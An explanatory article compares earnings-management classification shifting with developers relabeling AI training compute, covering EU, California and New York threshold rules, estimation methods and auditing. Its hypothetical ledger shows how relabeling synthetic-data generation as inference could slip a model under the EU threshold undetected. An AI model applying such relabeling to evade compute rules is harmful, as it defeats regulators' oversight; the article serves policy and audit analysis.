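# Classification shifting in company accounts as a precedent for relabeling AI training compute

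## What is classification shifting, and what would its equivalent be for AI compute?

Classification shifting means recording an expense on a different line of a company's accounts so that a closely watched subtotal improves while total profit stays the same. It is a form of earnings management, which in accounting research means using judgment in financial reporting to mislead outsiders about a company's performance or to influence a contract that depends on the reported figures. McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, found signs that managers do this in a large sample of US company accounts.

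Classification shifting has a possible counterpart in artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws place extra duties on the developer of an AI model once the computation used to train it exceeds a set amount. A developer could stay below that amount through compute relabeling, which means recording part of the training computation under another purpose, such as research, evaluation or serving customers. Total computation would stay the same, but the amount counted as training would fall. Rules for counting computation are new, whereas accountants and their regulators have struggled with classification shifting for decades, so their experience may suggest safeguards.

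### Down the income statement

An income statement starts with sales and subtracts one kind of cost after another. The sample company in *What is an income statement?*, a staff explainer from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has revenue of $835,000. Subtracting the cost of goods sold (direct costs such as raw materials and production labor) leaves a gross profit of $585,000. Subtracting overheads leaves an operating profit of $375,000. After interest and tax, net income, the "bottom line", is $291,000.

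A simpler company, which pays no interest or tax, has sales of 100, cost of goods sold of 60, and administrative expenses (short for selling, general and administrative expenses) of 25. Its core earnings are sales minus these two ordinary costs, or 15. McVay also leaves depreciation out of the costs and divides the result by sales to compare companies of different sizes, but the idea is the same.

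The company also has special items of 5. A special item is a material cost or gain from the continuing business that is unusual or infrequent, such as an equipment write-off or a restructuring cost. Subtracting the 5 leaves a profit of 10.

Investors care about the 15 as well as the 10 because they are trying to predict next year's profit. McVay notes that the closer a line is to sales, the more lasting it tends to be. The company will need administrators again next year, but it probably won't restructure again. Professional analysts typically leave special items out of their profit forecasts for the same reason, so a company can meet or miss the forecast on a figure well above the bottom line.

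Companies have had considerable freedom in how they calculate these subtotals. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards are used in much of the world, studied 100 companies and found that over 60 reported an operating profit, which they calculated in at least nine different ways (IASB, 2024). A new standard, IFRS 18, will define operating profit for accounting years that begin in 2027 or later.

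A loan contract may include a covenant, a condition the borrower must keep meeting, based on a subtotal such as earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). If the borrower relabels an ordinary expense as a special item, EBITDA goes up and the borrower may avoid violating the covenant. Fan, Thomas and Yu (2019), in *The Impact of Financial Covenants in Private Loan Contracts on Classification Shifting*, found this kind of misclassification among companies close to violating such a covenant.

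Managers' pay often depends on profit too. FW Cook, a pay consultancy, found in its *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* that 93% of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500 index used a profit measure in their annual bonus plans. That figure overstates how many companies' bonuses classification shifting could raise, because some of the measures, such as earnings per share, may be calculated from bottom-line profit, which shifting doesn't change. Gordon (2025), in *Annual Incentive Plan Design and Trends*, found the narrower measure of operating profit in 26.2% of large US companies' bonus formulas for 2024, with a median weight of half the bonus.

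Boards can also adjust profit before they calculate a bonus. Restructuring charges and legal settlements are among the common exclusions that Kesner and Pakela, in *Impact of Non-GAAP Earnings and Adjustments on Incentive Plan Payouts*, list. Adjusted figures of this kind are non-GAAP measures: the company defines them itself, outside the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) that govern US accounts. About two-thirds of S&P 500 companies announce them, and many use them in setting the chief executive's pay, according to Guest, Kothari and Pozen (2023), in *Why Do Large Positive Non-GAAP Earnings Adjustments Predict Abnormally High CEO Pay?*

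### How a miss becomes a beat

Suppose analysts have forecast core earnings of 17 for the simple company, but it is on track to report 15. Before the accounts come out, a manager moves 3 of administrative expenses into special items.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of goods sold | 60 | 60 |
| Administrative expenses | 25 | 22 |
| **Core earnings** | **15** | **18** |
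| Special items | 5 | 8 |
| **Profit** | **10** | **10** |

The company has turned a miss by 2 into a beat by 1 without changing what it sold or spent. This could have a large effect on a manager's bonus. Operating-profit bonuses in Gordon's sample start to pay out at a median of about 89% of target and reach their maximum at a median of about 110%. If this company's plan used core earnings with a target of 16.5, the move from 15 to 18 would take the manager from near the bottom of that range to near the top.

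In a real case of this kind, McVay recounts, the SEC determined that Borden, Inc. had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge when they belonged in selling, general and administrative expenses. Most opportunities are less blatant. A merging company's lawyers may work on both the merger and everyday business, so the company has to split their fees. A company that restructures may dismiss some people because of the restructuring and others it would have dismissed anyway. Honest accountants need discretion to divide these costs, and a manager can use the same discretion to improve a subtotal. McVay reserves the term classification shifting for deliberate misclassification, which breaks accounting rules, but an outsider reading the statement will often struggle to tell it from an honest judgment.

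### Other ways to reach 18

Managers have two better-known methods of improving reported earnings, and both change the bottom line.

Accrual manipulation changes *when* the accounts show a profit. Accruals are the entries that separate profit from cash, such as an allowance for customers who will never pay. A manager can raise this year's profit by setting that allowance too low, or by delaying the write-down of an asset that has lost value. If the simple company pushed 3 of administrative expenses into next year's accounts, it would report core earnings of 18 and a profit of 13. Next year's profit would be 3 lower because it would include those expenses.

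Real earnings management changes the spending or selling itself. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) found evidence that companies offered price discounts to lift sales temporarily, cut discretionary spending, and produced more goods than they needed. Overproduction spreads fixed factory costs over more units, so each unit sold appears cheaper to make. The simple company could cancel staff training that costs 3. It would again show 18 and 13, and the accounts would be accurate, but its staff would be untrained.

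Classification shifting has neither drawback, since no entry reverses the next year and no useful spending is cut. The expense will recur, though, and the manager will then have to hide it again or let core earnings drop. McVay argues that auditors may also put less effort into an error that doesn't change net income. Managers can also wait until the last moment to do it. Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley (2014), in *Earnings Management Constraints*, point out that real earnings management has to happen during the year, and accrual manipulation after the year ends but within the accounting system, while a manager can still reclassify an expense when the other options are no longer available.

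### One stock of chips, four uses

AI developers own or rent large numbers of specialized chips. "Compute" means both the calculating capacity of these chips and the calculations they perform. The usual measure of training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

Training produces a model. The chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In evaluation, the developer tests a model to find out what it can do and what risks it poses. Research experiments are trial runs, often smaller, that help the developer decide which ideas deserve a full training run. Inference is running a model to produce output, mainly to answer customers.

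Training in the narrow sense, meaning the final runs that produce a released model, takes a small share of AI developers' compute. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 9.6% of research and training compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. Final runs' share of computing operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

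The borders between the uses are blurry. Developers often run inference on one model to produce text for training another. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores, also consists largely of inference. So a record of what the chips did may not be enough to choose the right label without knowing what the output was for.

The word "training" can cover very different amounts of compute. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of spending that year went to the final training runs of released models. Counting experiments can also change which of two models used more compute. GPT-5's final run used less than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total when experiments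 are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to market pressure, and nothing in its account suggests relabeling.

### Why the training label matters

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities", unless shown otherwise, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That status brings extra obligations. Lawmakers like the measure because more compute tends to mean a more capable model and a richer developer, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They add that companies renting out the chips can help verify usage without seeing a developer's secrets.

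As a hypothetical example, a developer has the following ledger for one model, in units of 10^24 FLOP, and a law sets a threshold of 10 that applies only to the training line.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Training** | **11** | **9** |
| Research experiments | 12 | 14 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 |
| Inference | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** |

The developer has moved 2 from training to research experiments, which puts the model below the threshold even though the chips performed the same operations. Real rules about what counts as training are more complicated, but any rule that includes some computation and leaves out the rest has a boundary where relabeling can change the total.

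### The analogy and its first limit

Both tables have a fixed total, a subtotal with consequences, and some discretion over the labels, but the company wants to raise its subtotal while the developer wants to lower its own. A developer that actually trains with less compute to stay under the threshold has changed its activity rather than relabeled it. That is closer to real earnings management, and may be just what the lawmakers hoped for.

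*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that developers could exploit narrow counting rules, but accepts that some cases are unclear, such as basic research whose results later go into a model. Its most concrete example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, another model whose abilities the developer partly transferred to it. The example shows how much narrow counting rules can leave out, but it concerns a publicly quoted figure, not a false label in a report to a regulator.

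The concern about compute relabeling therefore rests on an analogy with company accounts. Developers may have a motive to relabel compute and enough discretion to do it, as company managers do with expenses, but this is not evidence that any developer has done so.

The analogy also weakens because company accounts record money, while a compute ledger records operations. Most expenses have an invoice and a payment behind them, but someone usually has to calculate the number of operations. One method multiplies the chips' top speed by the hours they ran and by their utilization, the fraction of that speed they achieved. For the chips in their study, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training. For the same rental bill, ten million chip-hours would then come to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP at the low end and 12 × 10^24 at the high end, on either side of the European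 threshold.

A developer can calculate compute more accurately than an outsider because it knows the model's exact size and how much data went through it. The result is still a calculation, and Casper and colleagues expect that developers will sometimes need estimates, for instance when they buy answers from another company's model and can see the price but not the compute. An auditor who doubts the 3 that moved into special items can at least start from the lawyers' bill, which establishes the amount even if the purpose is open to argument, whereas with compute the amount may be in dispute too.

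## Which computation counts as training under current AI rules?

Three laws tie a developer's duties to the amount of compute used to train a model: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for AI models, has published detailed guidance on which compute to count. The two state laws each cover this in a single sentence, and the wording is almost identical.

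### The European count

The European Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement of the AI Act on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), so they are the best available indication of how a regulator would interpret a developer's compute records. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

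Under the first of two compute thresholds, a model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only play chess falls outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

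The second threshold, in Article 51, is 10^25 FLOP. A model above it normally has "systemic risk" status, which obliges the developer to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it.

For the 10^23 threshold, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count cumulative training compute, which is broader. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes it as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data), fine-tuning (later training on smaller, more specialized data) and the generation of synthetic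 data (training material produced by AI models). As a general rule, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Counts toward 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
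| Training earlier models whose parameters go into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose abilities the new one copies |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught people something |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Most of these choices depend on how the compute contributes to the model. If an experiment improves the model only through what engineers learned from it, such as a better training method, its compute need not count, even if the improvement is large. The compute does count if the developer uses the parameters from that experiment as the starting point for the new model.

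Some compute is hard to classify. When a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, because the developer needed them to find the 10. When an experiment in generating synthetic data fails and the developer discards the results, the compute need not be counted. A developer that tries ten ways of generating data and keeps the output of one could regard the other nine as failed experiments or as rejected samples from a single search, and the guidance is unclear about which is right.

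Evaluations are similarly hard to classify, because the exemption covers only "purely diagnostic" ones. Developers also use evaluation results to choose between versions of a model or to decide what to train it on next, and it is less clear whether those evaluations qualify.

If a developer trains a new model on answers that an older model gave to customers, the inference that produced those answers both served the customers and generated training data. The Commission's annex on training compute has no example of this. Deciding how much of that compute counts as training is much the same problem as dividing the fees of lawyers who work on both a merger and everyday business.

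### Two ways to estimate, and a 30% margin

The Commission describes two methods of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, their running time in seconds, their top speed and their utilization: C = N × L × H × U. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours. At a top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilization, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

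The architecture-based method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many language models, the formula is approximately C = 6 × P × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the 10^25 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

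This formula covers learning from data but not generating it, so a developer has to add the compute for generating synthetic data separately, and the amount can be large. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token a model merely processes and 6 for each token it learns from. If a model generates 100 tokens and the developer keeps 10 of them to train another model of the same size, generation takes about 200 operations per parameter and one round of training on the 10 takes about 60. Leaving out the generation would then leave out most of the compute that the synthetic data required.

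The Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method that is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer can therefore report 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP if it believes the true amount lies between 6.3 × 10^24 and 11.7 × 10^24. It must document its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty. It compares the estimate, not the top of the range, with the threshold for notifying the Commission.

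Developers should make this estimate before the main pre-training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing how they arrived at it. If it doesn't, they should keep monitoring their compute but don't have to notify the Commission. The Commission may therefore never see the calculation that kept a model below the threshold unless it asks. It can ask because the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used, as Erben and colleagues point out.

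### A ledger with a total of 34

A hypothetical developer has the following ledger for one model, in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's upper threshold is 10. The synthetic data is not public. In the second column, the developer records the generation of this data as inference.

| | Following the guidelines | After relabeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2 | 2 |
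| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Cumulative training compute** | **10.5** | **9.0** |
| Evaluation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discarded experiments | 3 | 3 |
| Inference | 20 | 21.5 |
| **Total** | **34** | **34** |

The relabeling moves the model from just above the threshold to just below it without changing the total compute. The new label would not look strange in the developer's records, because generating synthetic data is technically inference and becomes training compute only through the later use of the output. The inference line also grows by only 7.5%, which could easily be mistaken for a month of heavier use.

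The 1.5 that moved is about 14% of the correct count, less than half the permitted 30% margin. An outsider who independently arrived at 10.5 would find it within 30% of the reported 9.0 and could not tell from the gap alone whether the developer had estimated badly or left something out.

This doesn't mean the margin permits the omission. The Commission explains the margin as an allowance for the difficulty of getting precise estimates, and a separate part of the annex covers which activities to include. A developer that knows about the 1.5 and leaves it out has estimated a different amount, rather than made an inaccurate estimate of the required one. In company accounts, this is the difference between misjudging how many customers will fail to pay and recording marketing expenses as restructuring costs. However, the annex doesn't make the distinction explicit, and its permission to use "any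 method" with an accurate enough result leaves some room for argument.

### One sentence in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, evaluation or discarded experiments, and it gives no estimation method or margin of error.

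The law requires the count to include the activities it names but doesn't limit it to them, so it is unclear whether compute used to generate synthetic data belongs in it. One could argue that the developer used this compute to train the model, since the model learned from the data. One could also argue that the legislature listed what it wanted to count and left out synthetic data generation.

The ledger above is too small for the choice to matter in California, where the threshold would be 100 in the same units. If every line were ten times larger, the named activities would come to 90, and synthetic data would add 15 to bring the total to 105. The model's legal status would then depend on whether California's rule counts synthetic data. Under the European guidelines, the developer would at least know that synthetic data counts.

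In California, a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as its training compute. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have fewer duties, including publishing a transparency report for each new model. The report must include the release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not state the amount of training compute, so readers could not use it to check the count.

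New York's wording is nearly the same. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's amended definitions, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and names the same activities. New York originally planned to combine the compute threshold with a $100 million cost threshold, but the final law follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

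New York may find it easier than California to clarify the count later. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. While California's SB 53 was still a bill, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation and a requirement for independent audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

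### Where the three laws stand at the end of 2026

The EU's obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order a model's withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

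The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes delays for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models went ahead as planned. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

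Regulators have had little time to test any of these definitions. SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and the EU has had full enforcement powers for four months. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

### Narrower and broader definitions

Researchers disagree about which computation should count as training. Erben and colleagues, who do not speak for the Commission, propose counting only operations that directly update the final model's parameters or create training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

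The second condition matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes into a model's attempts at a task. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They would include the search, because the moves were useful mainly for training that particular model at that stage.

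They would leave out most synthetic data because a developer can reuse it to train other models, as it can with human-written text, and because an auditor would struggle to establish which parts of a dataset came from a model. They acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission followed the recital in its guidelines.

Another of their proposals would affect the ledger even if synthetic data counted in principle. Unless the regulator asked, developers would not have to track minor activities in detail if together these made up less than 20% of training compute. They argue that such amounts are too small to matter when thresholds differ by factors of ten. This is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but the 1.5 in the ledger is 14% of training compute and determines the model's status. The Commission's annex contains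 no such exemption.

Casper and colleagues want a much broader count that includes all the compute a project uses on the way to the final system. They object to leaving out discarded branches of development and repeated calculations, both of which the Commission's final guidelines largely exclude. They would also count the training of "teacher" models from which a new model learns, and they credited the Commission's earlier draft with doing so. The final guidelines exempt the compute used to train the teacher, though they still count the compute used to generate training data with it if that data isn't public.

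Casper and colleagues propose two exceptions. The first covers freely available resources, such as public datasets. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own half-finished work, so they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released within, for example, six months before the project began. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data without such a condition.

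Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't penalized for safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exception because safety work is often hard to separate from capability work, and safety techniques can make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognize this problem and would require a justification that an auditor can check. Under the Commission's guidelines, fine-tuning counts whatever its purpose, because it changes the model's parameters.

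Applied to the ledger, these definitions give quite different results for the same model.

| Definition | What it counts | Result (10^24 FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and RAISE, named activities only | Pre-training, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 9.0 |
| Erben and colleagues | The same, if the synthetic data is reusable | 9.0 |
| European Commission | The same plus synthetic data | 10.5 |
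| Casper and colleagues | Everything except customer inference, and possibly evaluation | 13.5 to 14.0 |

The discarded experiments account for most of the difference between the last two rows. A broader definition would remove the incentive to relabel training as research, since both would count, but it would keep the boundary with customer inference, which is by far the largest line in the ledger and isn't included in any of these definitions. Counting all research would also make a model's total depend on how a developer divides shared experiments among several models.

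Casper and colleagues also suggest a separate cost threshold, so that a developer that used little compute might still come under the rules because of its spending. Human-written data, for example, is expensive but takes no compute, whereas generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but little money. A cost threshold might not catch relabeling, however, because a developer could classify both the operations and the cost of the chips as inference. Thresholds in tax law raise related questions about which costs count as research.

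### Checking a reported count

Erben and colleagues distinguish developers that underreport a model's compute from those that don't report the model at all. For underreporting, they first suggest requiring both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and comparing the two. In a set of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of noncompliance, but they note that the comparison cannot reliably detect fraud because the developer supplies the information for both estimates.

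The relabeled ledger would be well within these limits. A developer could also leave the synthetic data out of both estimates, and the two would then agree. The hardware-based method would reveal the missing 1.5 only if it covered all the chips, but its total would then also include the customer inference. Erben and colleagues list as a weakness of the method that it measures how much the chips did but cannot separate the operations by purpose.

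Cloud companies, which rent chips to many developers, could provide a more independent figure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) separates two tasks for them: measuring how much compute a customer used, and classifying what kind of work it was. The measurement gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run on that company's chips. For the ledger, the limit would be 34 if the developer rented everything from one company. This would confirm that the model could have exceeded the threshold, but not that it did.

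Cloud companies could help identify training by classifying the computation they host. Erben and colleagues explain that a large training run needs many closely connected chips for a long time, which a cloud company can see from its billing records. Synthetic data is harder to deal with. A cloud company that correctly classified its generation as inference would be repeating the developer's misleading label, and to avoid this it would have to know where the output went. There are also legal obstacles, since about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and some developers own their data centers or are part of the same company as their cloud provider.

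A regulator could also investigate models that perform unusually well on tests for their reported compute. This might expose a large omission, but better data or training methods can also explain a good result, and a 14% difference would be hard to notice. Employees are more likely to know what a batch of synthetic data was for. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations.

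Casper and colleagues propose that developers report each activity separately, stating its purpose, the calculation behind its compute figure, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then ask to see where the output of a particular inference job went. The final European guidelines require less. A notification needs a total compute figure and a description of how the developer estimated it, and developers below the threshold do not have to send one.

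## How do researchers detect ordinary expenses moved into special items?

Outsiders cannot tell from a company's accounts which expenses it has mislabeled, but they can look for the effects. If a company moves ordinary expenses into special items, its core earnings will look too high for its circumstances, and the excess should be larger where special items are larger. McVay turned this reasoning into a statistical test in 2006. Other researchers have since reused the test, tried to fix it and disputed what it shows.

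### Predicting core earnings

The test starts by predicting what each company's core earnings should have been. McVay used regression, a method that finds the weights with which several known quantities best predict another one. Core earnings (CE) are again a share of sales, so the simple company scores 0.15. With t standing for the current year, the equation is:

CE(t) = b0 + b1 × CE(t−1) + b2 × ATO(t) + b3 × ACC(t−1) + b4 × ACC(t) + b5 × GROWTH(t) + b6 × DECLINE(t) + error

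| Predictor | Reason for including it | Median weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CE(t−1): last year's core earnings | Profitability tends to last | 0.74 |
| ATO(t): asset turnover, or sales divided by net operating assets | Companies with high sales for their assets tend to earn less per sale | −0.002 |
| ACC(t−1): last year's accruals | Profit that comes from accruals lasts less well than profit that comes from cash | −0.18 |
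| ACC(t): this year's accruals | Very good and very bad years go with large changes in accruals | 0.18 |
| GROWTH(t): percentage change in sales | Growing sales spread fixed costs more thinly | 0.05 |
| DECLINE(t): the same change if sales fell, otherwise zero | Costs fall more slowly than they rise | 0.21 |

The last two weights add together when sales fall, so a 10% fall in sales lowers predicted core earnings, as a share of sales, by 2.6 percentage points, while a 10% rise raises them by about half a point. Accruals here are net income minus cash from operations, divided by sales.

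McVay used US company data from 1988 to 2003, which gave 76,901 company-years (one company in one year). She ran the regression separately for each industry and year, 599 times in all, so that a bad year for an industry would lower the prediction for every company in it. She left each company out of the regression that produced its own prediction, because a company that shifted heavily would otherwise have helped to raise that prediction.

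The predictions were fairly good, with the median regression explaining 78% of the variation in core earnings. Unexpected core earnings are reported core earnings minus predicted core earnings. If the equation predicts 15 for the simple company and the company reports 18, its unexpected core earnings are 3, or 0.03 of sales. That alone isn't evidence of shifting, since roughly half of all companies will beat their prediction in a given year.

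### The link with special items

The evidence comes from a second regression, which relates unexpected core earnings to special items in the same year:

Unexpected CE(t) = a0 + a1 × SI(t) + error

SI is special items as a share of sales. It is positive when they reduce profit and zero when they increase it. If companies label their expenses honestly and the predictions are sound, a1 should be about zero.

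McVay estimated a1 at 0.022, with a t-statistic of 4.61. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually treat a value beyond about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance. Each extra dollar of special items was associated with 2.2 cents more core earnings than predicted, so by this estimate about 2.2% of reported special items were ordinary expenses.

That averages $287,000 per company-year across the whole sample, or about half a cent per share. In the 8,043 company-years with special items of at least 5% of sales, the average was $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share. These amounts are small, but three cents per share would more than cover the gap for a company that is one cent short of its forecast.

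The positive sign is surprising because companies with large special items are usually in trouble. Their core earnings averaged a loss of 14% of sales, compared with a profit of 9.5% for the other companies. The positive relation appears only after the first regression adjusts for this poor performance, so if the adjustment is wrong, the second regression will give the wrong answer.

### Why the next year matters

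In a year with a large charge, core earnings might be unexpectedly high for reasons other than shifting. For example, a company might close a loss-making factory, record the closure cost as a special item, and earn more from its remaining factories.

The two explanations imply different core earnings next year. If the simple company reports 18 because it moved 3 of administrative expenses into special items, the 3 will return to core expenses next year and core earnings will drop back to 15. If it reports 18 because closing a factory saved 3, core earnings will stay at 18.

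McVay therefore predicted the *change* in core earnings from one year to the next, using similar predictors, and related the unexpected part of that change to the earlier year's special items. The larger the special items, the more the change in core earnings fell short of the prediction. The coefficient was −0.010 (t = −2.24) for all companies and −0.025 (t = −3.20) for those with large special items.

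For the whole sample, this reversal was less than half of the original excess of 0.022, possibly because some companies had another special item the next year and could hide the same expenses again. Eastman Kodak, for instance, reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten out of twelve years. When McVay allowed for these repeated special items, the coefficient was −0.026 for companies without a special item the next year, about the size of the original excess. For companies with one, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

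This is what one would expect from shifting, but it also shows that the method misses companies that hide the same expense every year. Their core earnings from last year are already inflated, and so is the prediction based on them, so this year's earnings don't look unexpected. McVay therefore describes her estimate as a lower bound.

She also checked whether the type of charge mattered. Everyday costs are much easier to hide in a restructuring charge than in a loss on the sale of a building. She collected 190 company-years with large special items from the accounts of S&P 500 companies between 1996 and 2000 and sorted the charges by hand.

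| Type of special item | Unexpected core earnings, same year | Unexpected change, next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room to hide expenses (such as restructuring and merger costs) | 0.268 | −0.132 |
| Little room (write-offs of equipment and goodwill, losses on asset sales) | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.181 |

Only the charges in which companies could hide ordinary expenses show an excess followed by a reversal. The other charges are followed by an unexpected rise, as might happen if the companies had really become more efficient. The sample is small and contains only large companies, but this is probably the paper's most persuasive result, because a general fault in the predictions would not obviously affect only one type of charge.

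### Just meeting the forecast

Managers who shift expenses deliberately should do so most when it helps them meet analysts' forecasts. McVay tested this on 42,464 company-years with forecasts. In companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by one cent, each dollar of special items was associated with 2.7 cents more unexpected core earnings than in other companies, and the reversal was also larger. The difference disappeared when she widened the group to every company that met or beat its forecast, by any margin.

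The "just met" group includes nearly half of the company-years, but the result is much stronger among companies with the highest share prices relative to the accounting value of their equity. Investors expect these companies to grow, and their shares tend to fall sharply after a missed forecast. Among those that just met the forecast, the estimate rises to 16.2% of special items. Once this group has its own term in the regression, just meeting the forecast makes no difference to the same-year estimate for other companies, so the evidence about forecasts comes mostly from growth companies.

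### The problem with accruals

The most serious objection concerns the use of this year's accruals to predict core earnings. Accruals are net income minus cash from operations, and net income includes special items. A special item that involves no cash therefore reduces accruals, and so reduces predicted core earnings. As a result, special items can be correlated with unexpected core earnings even if nobody has shifted any expenses.

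Suppose the simple company writes off equipment worth 10. Ignoring tax, its net income falls by 10 and its cash doesn't change, so its accruals fall by 0.10 of sales. Current accruals have a weight of 0.18, so predicted core earnings fall by 0.018 of sales, say from 15 to 13.2. Actual core earnings stay at 15 because the write-off is a special item. The test therefore shows unexpected core earnings of 1.8 in a company with a large special item, although the company put every expense on the right line.

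The same arithmetic can also produce an apparent reversal. In the equation for next year's change, the median weight on the earlier year's accruals is −0.15, so the write-off raises the predicted change by 0.015 of sales. If core earnings stay at 15, they fall 1.5 short of the prediction. A genuine write-off can therefore produce both an excess and a reversal, the combination that was supposed to identify shifting.

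The original result may still hold despite this. Companies often write off equipment because business is bad, so it may be right to lower the prediction for them. McVay included current accruals for that reason. The equation gives accruals from special items the same weight as other accruals, so the bias depends on whether both are equally closely related to performance.

She reported the problem herself and reran the test with three other treatments of accruals.

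| Accruals used in the prediction | Same-year coefficient | Next-year coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All accruals (the main test) | 0.022 | −0.010 |
| Excluding an estimate of noncash special items | −0.032 | 0.010 |
| Excluding all special items | −0.069 | 0.052 |
| No accruals at all | −0.174 | 0.060 |

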